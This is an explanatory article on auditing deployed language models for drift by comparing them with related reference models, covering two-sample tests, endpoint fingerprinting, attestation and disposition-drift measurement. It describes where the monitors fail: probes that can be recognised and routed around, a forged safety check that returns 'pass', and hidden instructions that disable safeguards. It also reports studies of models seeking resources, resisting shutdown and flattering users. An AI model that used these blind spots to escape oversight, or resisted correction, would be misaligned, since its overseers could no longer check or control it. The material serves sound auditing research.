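# Detecting anomalous behaviour in deployed AI models by comparison with models of the same lineage

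## What a comparison with a related model can and cannot show

Developers often replace language models and adjust them between releases. To check whether a deployed model has begun to misbehave, people commonly compare it with a related model: an earlier version, the more general model it was made from, or another model from the same training process. Models related in this way form a lineage, and the one used as the standard of comparison is the reference model. An anomaly is behaviour that differs from the reference model's by more than chance and expected changes can explain.

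Suppose an auditor tested a company's recruiting model in spring and has to judge it again in autumn. She has the spring answers and can still query one older version, but she doesn't have the weights or a list of correct answers. She can put the spring questions to the autumn model and see which answers changed. If none did, she has some evidence that the model still behaves as it did in spring, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the spring model behaved well.

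*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes nearly this situation with real models. In September 2025, four models from different developers decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same, and the founders differed only in name and university. A year later, Google had shut down one of the models, Mistral had retired another, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the access route the audit used. The fourth, a version of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with a fixed date in its name, was still available but showed a different pattern of preferences.

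### What relatives inherit

Models are trained in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It then trains on another 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by 50 to 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is poor at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference tuning trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. For the larger Olmo model, the base stages took about 47 days and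 the later ones about nine.

A short training stage can change a model's behaviour a good deal, so days of computing are a crude measure of a stage's influence. Still, the later stages work with what the base model provides. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, points out that this stage reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. A tuned model therefore keeps the knowledge, gaps and habits of its base except where tuning changed them.

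Sibling models share a base model but differ in their later training. The Olmo team made three kinds of model from one base: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two siblings whose reinforcement learning runs never share weights. A fault introduced during one of these runs does not appear in the other unless both runs got it from a common source.

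The response a user receives also depends on more than the model's weights. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the other parts of an endpoint, the named service through which customers reach a model: standing instructions, systems that fetch documents, filters against misuse, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. Providers change these on their own schedules, often without changing the endpoint's name.

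An evaluator can therefore choose among several kinds of reference, and each narrows down the source of a difference in its own way.

| Reference | What it shares with the deployed model | Where a difference can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining | All later training, and serving |
| Checkpoint from an intermediate stage | Everything up to that stage | The stages after it, and serving |
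| Sibling | The base model, often some tuning data | The separate tuning runs |
| Matched control (a sibling trained without one suspect ingredient) | Everything except that ingredient | The ingredient, or the randomness of training |
| Previous version | Anything from most of the weights to some of the data | Whatever the developer changed |
| Stored answers from the same endpoint | The name, and often the weights | Serving changes, or a silent replacement |
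| The same model under other conditions | The weights | The conditions |

Choosing the right reference model takes some care even when all the weights are public. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints, with a base, a fine-tuned and a preference-tuned model for each lineage. For one lineage, InternLM2, the developer had released two plausible base models: the fine-tuned model's parent and a version with extra pretraining. If the second had been the reference, the effects of its extra pretraining would have looked like effects of fine-tuning.

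A few developers publish a checkpoint from every major stage, as the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does. Outsiders usually have much less information. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) used 24 criteria to score how fully 41 releases of comparatively open models disclosed their pretraining. The 27 that offered weights but little else met about five criteria on average. From one release to the next within a family, disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. An outsider often cannot tell whether two models with the same family name share a corpus.

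### Why the reference is usually a relative

It would be better to use an independent standard, such as a set of correct answers or a model from another developer that everyone accepts as healthy. The auditor in the example faces several obstacles to using one.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that methods which read a model's internal states are sensitive but need access that outside evaluators lack when the weights are closed. These evaluators see only the model's answers, and they can rarely tell from an answer alone whether it is unusual for that model.

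Once a provider retires a model, auditors can compare newer versions only with the answers already stored from it. They can't test the old model on questions they think of later. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods range from none to six months, and that OpenAI gave three months' notice for gpt-4.1 although it had promised six in its policy.

For some behaviour, nobody agrees on the right answer. All the models in Facchini's audit gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. This could be a bias or a sensible reading of a weak signal, and Facchini declines to call the premium unfair because there might be an economic case for it. We can still measure whether the premium changed between related models, even though no answer key can settle whether it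 is right.

Another developer's model is a poor baseline for detecting that change. In September 2026 the premium ranged from 0.34 to 0.77 standard deviations of the amount invested, across six models from five developers. Over the preceding year, gpt-4.1's own premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37. A shift of 0.10 is hard to detect when models differ by as much as 0.43, but comparing gpt-4.1 with its own earlier answers at least has a chance of finding it. Even then, the drop was close to the limit of what the comparison could detect. It was statistically significant when Facchini treated each query as a separate observation, but not when the test allowed for the small number of founder names. There was firmer evidence that nine measured preferences, taken together, had changed.

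### What cancels in the subtraction

Comparing a model with a related one makes a change easier to see because most of what the two share does not show up as a difference. For the same reason, the comparison does not reveal faults that both models have.

Take some unwanted behaviour, and suppose for the moment that people agree on a rate *b* at which it is acceptable. Then write

deployed model's rate = *b* + *s* + *d*

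reference model's rate = *b* + *s* + *r*

where *s* is the shared fault, present in both models, and *d* and *r* are the deviations that each model has on its own. Subtracting one from the other gives

difference = *d* − *r*

and *s* is gone, however large it was. So is *b*.

Let *b* be 2%, and suppose the shared fault adds 10 points and neither model has a deviation of its own. Both measurements are then 12%, and the difference is zero. Facchini's two Mistral models come close to this pattern, if one counts their premium for graduates of elite universities as a fault. The premium was about 24,000 euros in the older model and about 20,000 in its successor, and the test did not detect a difference between them. An auditor who looked only at the change in the premium would have had nothing to report.

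The same problem occurs in software testing. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) examined automatic tests for an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of the pattern flown by a circling aircraft, but it calculated the expected width using the simulator's own code. When Canedo planted a fault that shrank the pattern by 24%, far outside the 6% tolerance, the expected width shrank too and the test passed. After Canedo took the expected width from published flight procedure instead, the test suite caught 8 more of 46 planted faults. The study has one author and covers one system, so its numbers do not carry over to language models, but comparing related models hides shared faults in the same way, because a fault present in both cancels out.

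If the deployed model adds a fault of its own, *d* = 4, its measured rate rises to 16% while the reference's stays at 12%. The 4-point difference is an exact measure of what changed, but the deployed model is 14 points above the acceptable rate. The comparison cannot detect the other 10 points because the reference has them too.

The reference can also be the faulty model. With *s* and *d* at zero and *r* = 5, the measurement is a healthy 2% for the deployed model and 7% for the reference, and the 5-point gap makes the healthy model look anomalous. This can happen when the baseline is recorded at a bad time. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable and that OpenAI rolled back within four days. The repaired model would have differed from any baseline recorded during those four days.

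The additive form is a simplification, because one bad answer can have two causes and still counts once. If the three sources of error in the 16% example occurred independently, the measured error rate would be about 15.3% for the deployed model and 11.8% for the reference, a difference of 3.5 points where the true addition was 4. The shared fault cancels out of the comparison and also makes the new fault look slightly smaller. A shared fault may also show up unequally in the two models. Later training may dampen it or bring it out in one of them, and then part of *s* remains after the subtraction and looks like something new. The additive form is still right that a difference between two models contains no information about whatever they do alike.

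Evaluators often use another language model, called a judge, to score answers, and judges make mistakes. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots and biases matter less in a before-and-after comparison, because they cancel out as long as they stay the same on both sides. The comparison will still miss a change that falls wholly within a blind spot.

### Changed, worse, or unacceptable

People use comparisons with a related model to ask three separate questions: whether anything has changed, whether it has changed for the worse, and whether the behaviour is acceptable at all.

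Comparison with a related model is best at showing whether anything has changed. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, define a behavioural shift as a change in a measured behaviour, from one version to the next, that exceeds a chosen threshold. In their invented example, a medical model tells users with urgent symptoms to call for help 85% of the time. The figure rises to 90% after fine-tuning, then falls to 20% after a change of prompt. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second change is a shift. Someone with only the final model could study it at length without learning whether it had always behaved that way.

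A comparison that finds no difference in answers does not prove that the models are the same. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) reports two add-on sets of weights for the same model, trained towards mutually exclusive answers on 32 cases. When the test prompts left out the policy text on which the answers depended, the two produced identical plans on all 80 cases tried. This is a single observation, so it does not show how often this happens. A single overall score could also hide a change. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a hosted model's bias halved between June and August while a neighbouring one did not change.

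Comparing two models can show that behaviour has changed, but someone has to decide whether the change is for the worse. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering or refusing. It adds that a count above zero is not in itself a failure, since an update may improve the system. Kaplan sorts answers into categories and labels one of them aligned, so a model that hedges about taking extra resources counts as not aligned. This is a judgement, as Kaplan acknowledges, but a milder one than setting an acceptable rate.

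The choice of measure can change the conclusion even when it is clear which direction of change would be an improvement. In Facchini's audit, the elite advantage in the amount given to funded founders fell from about 30,000 euros to 9,000 with DeepSeek's newer model, which looks like progress. But over the same year, the gap in funding rates between elite and other founders grew from 7 percentage points to 33.

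Comparison with a related model cannot show whether the behaviour is acceptable at all, because that depends on *b*, which drops out of the difference along with *s*. In the medical example, 85% and 90% count as no shift, yet both versions fail to send at least one urgent case in ten for help. Someone has to judge whether that is acceptable using a standard from outside the comparison. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports a similar limit in tests that gave fault detectors a healthy run of an AI agent to compare with the suspect one. The extra run helped with several kinds of fault, but not with a bypassed safety check. On a harmless request, the real check and the forged one both return "pass", so a detector needs to know what the check was supposed to do to tell them apart.

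Regulation already relies on comparisons of this kind. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require developers to publish certain safety summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that similarity to a model already shown to comply can also exempt a developer from independent external evaluation. The information needed to show similarity is typically available only for models from the same provider, so the reference model will usually be a related one. If the first model's evaluators missed a fault that its successor shares, the successor can still qualify as similar, and the developer can skip the external evaluation that might have found the fault.

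## Testing whether an endpoint still gives the same distribution of answers

An auditor who repeats the spring questions in autumn will get some different answers even if nobody has changed the endpoint. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it takes the most probable token. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, so the auditor has to compare how often each answer comes up in spring and in autumn.

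Statisticians make this comparison with a two-sample test. Researchers have built several versions for language models. These versions differ mainly in what the auditor must keep from the reference and how small a change they can detect.

### How the test works

The auditor fixes a set of prompts and samples several answers to each from both the reference and the endpoint, using the same settings. She then computes a distance, a number that grows as the two sets of answers become less alike.

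To learn how large the distance gets by chance, she pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes the distance again. She repeats this hundreds of times. If nothing has changed, the observed distance should be typical of these random splits. The p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one. If it falls below a threshold set in advance, usually 5%, she rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same.

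Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this procedure to language model endpoints. Their distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel *k*, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Let *x* and *x′* be two answers from the reference, *y* and *y′* two answers from the endpoint, and E the average over all such pairs. Then

MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

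The MMD is large when answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source. Energy distance follows the same idea but starts from a measure of dissimilarity, *d*:

energy distance = 2E[*d*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*d*(*x*, *x′*)] − E[*d*(*y*, *y′*)]

If *d* is simply 1 − *k*, the two formulas give the same number.

Suppose the only prompt asks for a colour. The reference answers "blue" three times and "red" once, and the endpoint answers "red" three times and "blue" once. Let *k* be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Half of the pairs within each sample match, and so do 6 of the 16 pairs across the samples, so the MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. The eight answers can be divided between the reference and the endpoint, four each, in 70 ways, and 34 of these give a distance of at least 0.25. The p-value is therefore 0.49, so the auditor has no evidence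 of a change, even though the model's preference appears to have reversed. If the reference had answered "blue" all four times and the endpoint "red" all four times, only 2 of the 70 divisions would have given a distance at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.03.

Exact matching works for one-word answers but not for paragraphs, because two long answers are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues instead used a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It takes little compute and needs few samples, but it can miss some differences no matter how many answers the auditor collects.

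### What different versions detect

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia fragment, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. They tried the test on models altered by quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save money, and by watermarking, which adjusts word choice so that software can later recognise the text. The test's median power, or probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Its power was much lower for the mildest alteration, a 16-bit copy of the model.

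They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using the weights Meta had published as the reference. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the reference, and each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia prompts, answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the reference about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another developer.

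An auditor who has the reference weights can make fewer calls to the endpoint. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) took one answer from the endpoint for each of 100 prompts and drew 100 answers to each prompt from their own copy of the model. They scored every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words came, then ranked the endpoint's score against the 100 reference scores. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Ranks that cluster over many prompts are evidence that the models differ.

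Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends only some requests to an altered model. They varied the share of these requests from none to all and averaged each test's power, or chance of detecting the change, over that range. For a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model, the average was 0.39 for the rank test and 0.21 for the MMD test. For hidden instructions designed to disable the model's safeguards, the rank test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

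Published results differ on how well the MMD test detects quantization. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used the same kernel, answer length and temperature as Gao and colleagues, but found power below 20% for a quantized small model, and usually close to the 5% expected by chance. The choice of models and prompts may explain part of the gap. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detection rate from one paper holds for another model or another kind of change.

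The model computes probabilities for many tokens, but a sampled answer shows the user only the token that was picked. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities on request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", asked for one token of output, and recorded these log probabilities. To compare two models, they averaged each token's value over ten requests to each model, took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and shuffled the requests between the models to get a p-value.

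To compare methods, they made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, some with only a single step of fine-tuning. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and the MMD test 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost 14 cents with log-probability tracking and $146 with the MMD test. However, log-probability tracking only works on endpoints that return log probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, did so.

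In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recovered much of this sensitivity from answers alone. Their method uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most probable first token. At temperature 0, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the weights. With a border input, tiny variations in the computation make the answer differ between runs, and a small change to the weights can break the tie so that only one answer remains. The auditor finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

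A single border input gives frequent false alarms. With a two-way tie, three answers from an unchanged model all agree a quarter of the time, which looks as if the tie has broken. The method therefore averages over five prompts, comparing three new answers to each with 50 stored ones. It reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for the MMD test at temperature 0 at the same cost. A search of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thorough the search was.

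*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts that works for any endpoint. The system collects 800 short answers and uses an embedding model to turn each into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the old and new vectors, then adds up the distances.

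Monitoring also carries a higher risk of false alarms than a one-off audit because the test is repeated. An auditor who tests every hour at the 5% level would have about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm per day, if the tests were independent. To limit false alarms, Leshin and colleagues combine the p-values into a running measure of evidence and declare a change only when that measure passes a threshold. In their trials, replacing, upgrading or quantizing the model, or switching the serving software, set off an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. These are individual demonstrations, so they do not establish how often the system would catch such changes.

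| Test | What the auditor needs from the reference | What each check requests from the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| MMD on answers | About 10 answers to each of 25 prompts | The same number of new answers |
| Rank-based uniformity | A working copy of the model, with its probabilities | One answer to each of 100 prompts |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from about 10 one-token answers | The same again |
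| Border inputs | 50 one-token answers to each of 5 tied prompts | 3 one-token answers to each prompt |
| Embedding fingerprint | 800 short answers, stored as vectors | 800 new short answers |

An outsider cannot run the rank test on a closed model, because the test requires the weights. The other tests need only stored records of the old version, though the auditor has to find the border inputs while that version is still running.

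### When the servers change and the model does not

The tests assume that an unchanged model keeps the same distribution, but the computers that run it add some variation. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly affects the computed probabilities. Providers also spread requests over different kinds of hardware. The same prompt can produce different answers within a minute, even at temperature 0.

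Some OpenAI responses carry a metadata field named system_fingerprint, but its values vary too much to show whether an endpoint still gives the same distribution of answers. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new value as a signal that the system behind the endpoint has changed. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of this field under six model names, keeping the prompt, account, random seed and other settings fixed, with the temperature at 0. Each name returned between 37 and 223 distinct values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. The values varied even for names with a fixed date in them, which are supposed to refer to one unchanging version.

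The field does carry some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 values with the version dated August 2024, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that version. But OpenAI has not published exactly what the values mean, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not test whether answers differed between them. A new value could reflect a different server running the same weights. There is some evidence that such changes can be harmless, since Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked log-probabilities and found no change in the August 2024 version between June and December 2025. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies cover different months and the tracking used a high threshold that would have missed small shifts.

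More direct evidence comes from running the same weights on different hardware. When Zhu and colleagues moved three models from one type of graphics processor to another, the MMD test reported a difference in 8% to 14% of trials, although they had set its false-alarm rate to 5%. The rank test reported one in 6% to 9%. A sensitive test may be detecting a real difference caused by the hardware rather than by a change in the model. In December 2025 the fingerprinting system of Leshin and colleagues reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

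An auditor can reduce such alarms by collecting the reference answers over several days, so that they include ordinary variation between servers. She can also run a null test, comparing the unchanged endpoint with itself, before trusting the threshold. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did something similar when they monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. They compared each day's values with the previous day's and reported a change only when the difference exceeded the endpoint's recent average by 12 standard deviations. That left 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on endpoints serving open-weight models. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details and two did not reply.

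Detected changes are rarely confirmed. When Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days, they found eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

### Changes in behaviour under a familiar name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks, without a formal two-sample test. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The drop seems to reflect a change in how the model responded to the prompt rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version gave it, with answers averaging 638 characters, while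 the June version usually gave a bare answer and called nearly every number composite. Half the numbers were composite, so this was enough to score about 50%. Without the request for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often the final answer changed between versions. On questions about how many "happy numbers" lie in a given range, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed. This count needs the same correction as any other distance, because the same version sometimes gives different answers to the same question. The study used a temperature of 0.1, which keeps this variation low, and accuracy on these questions fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, which is far too large a drop for sampling to explain. OpenAI had labelled the two versions with their dates, so the study showed how much an update could change a model's answers but did not detect a secret change.

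In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking over 20-turn conversations, with another language model playing a troubled user. Research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery, pushing back or treating a delusion as true. The results for the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 were the reverse of those from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, for the same endpoint name in August. The new study adapted SpiralBench's method, so the two tests were not run under identical conditions. The word "latest" in the name also indicates that OpenAI may replace the model. Even so, a researcher who cited the August result in October by the endpoint's name would have described the wrong behaviour.

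OpenAI provides chatgpt-4o-latest so that developers can test the model people use on the ChatGPT website. But the same study found that the website version referred users to outside help 40 times as often as that endpoint did. An auditor who found that the endpoint had not changed would therefore learn little about the website.

### What the result leaves open

A test can reject an endpoint because of a harmless difference. In one of Zhu and colleagues' audits, the MMD test flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial because the provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. MMD also doesn't reliably measure differences in quality. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. Some pairs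 of models had a large MMD between them but were equally inaccurate, because they failed in different ways.

If the auditor's test does not reject the hypothesis that the endpoint is unchanged, there may still be a change that is smaller than her minimum detectable drift or that her prompts don't elicit. If an update makes a model do something harmful in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, a sample of 250 answers has about a 2.5% chance of including even one example, and one odd answer would hardly change the distance. If the behaviour appears only after a particular phrase, or late in a long conversation, short prompts without that phrase will never trigger it.

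The more sensitive tests partly get around this, because retraining tends to change a model's answers on unrelated subjects too. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change with Wikipedia prompts more than half the time after only 42 training steps. An auditor might therefore detect retraining without ever triggering the behaviour it introduced. But the change in unrelated answers can be very small. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had much more trouble detecting LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. And a provider who adds a filter for certain requests may leave all other answers unchanged.

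These tests assume that the provider isn't trying to defeat them. A provider who recognises the probes can send them to the old model, or tune the new one to answer them as the old one did. Border inputs and one-letter prompts are cheap but easy to recognise. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations with users, though they did not try their test against a provider who knew how it worked. Ordinary restrictions can also interfere with testing. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible.

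Ristea and Mavroudis recommend splitting the probes into a public set that anyone can use to repeat a check and a private set that the auditor replaces over time. If answers to the public probes stay the same while answers to the private ones change, the provider may have adapted to the public set. The private probes guard against this only as long as they look like normal traffic.

### Proof from the provider

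A cooperative provider can offer stronger evidence than a sample of answers. If the auditor has the reference weights and knows the random seed behind an answer, she can repeat the random choices on her own copy and compare the two answers token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) contrasts this check with the MMD and rank tests, which compare only distributions. The auditor cannot use this check on a closed model, because she cannot get the weights.

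Hardware attestation lets anyone check, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from a particular configuration of weights and software. The provider runs the model inside a protected part of the processor, which records the weights and software loaded there and signs each answer with a key tied to that record. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, this would expose even a change that the provider had tuned to escape behavioural tests. However, the method depends on the provider setting up the system honestly, and it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process. It would also need hardware and key management that AI services do not yet have at commercial scale.

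Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace trust in the hardware, but they are slow. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

Attestation would identify the exact configuration, whereas the statistical tests compare answers. Replacing one server program with an equivalent one would therefore produce a new record even if no user could notice the difference. If the many system_fingerprint values reflect real differences in configuration, an auditor of such a service would need a list of approved configurations, and someone would have to test the behaviour of each before adding it.

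## Measuring how far a model's dispositions have moved

A two-sample test can show that an endpoint's answers have changed, but an auditor usually wants to know something more specific, such as whether the model has become more willing to help with crime or less willing to let its operators switch it off. Kaplan calls stable tendencies like these a model's dispositions, and a change in them disposition drift.

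To measure drift, an evaluator puts the same questions to the deployed model and to a reference model. A judge labels each answer as aligned or not aligned, and the share of aligned answers is the model's aligned rate. The drift is the deployed model's aligned rate minus the reference model's, in percentage points. If the reference model gives the aligned answer 97% of the time and the deployed model 85%, the drift is −12 points.

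Kaplan objects that most studies of drift report how far a model has moved without working out how large a gap chance alone could produce. Kaplan compared each language model with itself, to measure the gap due to chance, and then with copies made worse on purpose, to check that the method detects a real change.

### From questions to a drift figure

Kaplan tested two open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase. The test uses questions called stems, each designed to test one disposition. Another language model paraphrased the stems, so each comes in six wordings, called probes.

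Thirty stems, or 180 probes, deal with self-interest, where the aligned answer declines resources, access or autonomy that the model doesn't need for its task. Thirty more stems deal with oversight, where the aligned answer accepts that the operator may stop or modify the model. Kaplan added 35 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, without paraphrases, and counted a refusal as aligned.

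The 180 probes consist of 30 questions, called stems, each worded six ways. A model's answers to the six wordings tend to agree, so the probes carry less information than 180 unrelated questions would. Kaplan therefore resamples whole stems. Each resample draws 30 stems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and computes the drift from all the answers to those stems. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 resamples form the confidence interval, and the test detects drift if that interval excludes zero.

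The analysis also pairs the two models' answers probe by probe. A probe that is hard for both models lowers both rates, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both adjustments and recommends that developers publish paired differences whenever they compare models.

### How much an unchanged model appears to drift

As a null test, Kaplan had every version of each model answer every probe twice, then compared the two sets of answers. Both sets come from the same model, so the true difference between their scores is zero for any judge, however biased, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. Kaplan first used the method there, to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

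The measured difference still varies by chance. On self-interest, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of them for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests. Chance should produce two in 40, so the intervals are about as wide as they should be.

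However, the null test accounts only for noise present in its two samples. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on different servers, its readings differed by up to about 3 points. An evaluator who measures the reference on one machine and the new version on another could mistake this difference for drift. Kaplan recommends running all versions on the same server, which is easy with open weights but impossible for customers of a hosted model.

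The earlier study also checked for faults in the set-up by running the model with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. The standard acceptance rule leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so any real gap in the judge's scores had to come from a mistake in the experiment. This check exposed two such mistakes during development.

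### The smallest drift a test can find

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true drift that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For that probability and a test at the usual 5% significance level, it equals 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The test detects drift when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because estimates scatter around the true drift, the true drift must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of estimates to reach it.

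With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time. Its answers vary little, so 30 stems are enough to detect a drift of about 3 points. Answers from Llama, and from Qwen with reasoning off, vary more, so the smallest drift detectable with the same stems is about 6.5 to 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift is between 11 and 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many stems. A better judge would help much less, since the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in self-interest comparisons and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest.

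Rare behaviour needs far larger samples. Suppose a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update. If every reply were independent, the number needed from each model would be roughly

replies = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With 0.004 and 0.009, this comes to about 4,000. The expected counts show why it takes so many. In 500 replies from each model, the evaluator would expect two misaligned answers from the old version and four or five from the new one, and chance often produces a gap that small. In 4,000 replies, she would expect 16 and 36. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, automates this calculation, and can also allow for questions that are hard for both models.

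In practice the replies are not independent. In Kaplan's data, answers to paraphrases were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of replies needed to about 12,000. An evaluator who collected 4,000 replies by asking eight questions 500 times each would still learn about only eight questions. Kaplan makes this point about a well-known set of eight questions that Betley and colleagues used to study misalignment caused by narrow tuning.

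An evaluator can detect a shift more easily with questions that the reference model often, but not always, answers in an aligned way. If the aligned rate starts near 0% or 100%, the model's inclination can change considerably while the rate hardly moves.

### Putting a limit on "no drift"

If the test finds no drift, the evaluator should report how large a drift it could have missed. Kaplan uses an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the comparison's 90% interval. In one comparison that found no drift, the estimate was −1.2 points and the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound was ±2.9. That is tight enough to be useful, though it leaves out the variation between servers. Another comparison, between the unmodified Llama and a copy tuned on correct medical advice, also found no drift. Its estimate was −2.2 points, but its bound was ±8.6, so it could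 have missed a sizeable change.

Kaplan worked out these bounds after seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports bounds of the same type and warns that they only rule out effects larger than the bound and don't establish that two models are equivalent. If a bound is larger than any difference one could reasonably ignore, the result is inconclusive.

To claim equivalence, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how much drift is too small to matter. Otherwise she can look at the interval and call whatever it contains acceptable. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose ±5 points in advance because the models to be distinguished differed by 30 to 48 points. That reasoning doesn't carry over to safety, because 5 points more compliance could matter a great deal to a customer whose model handles dangerous requests.

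### Separating harmful content from tuning as such

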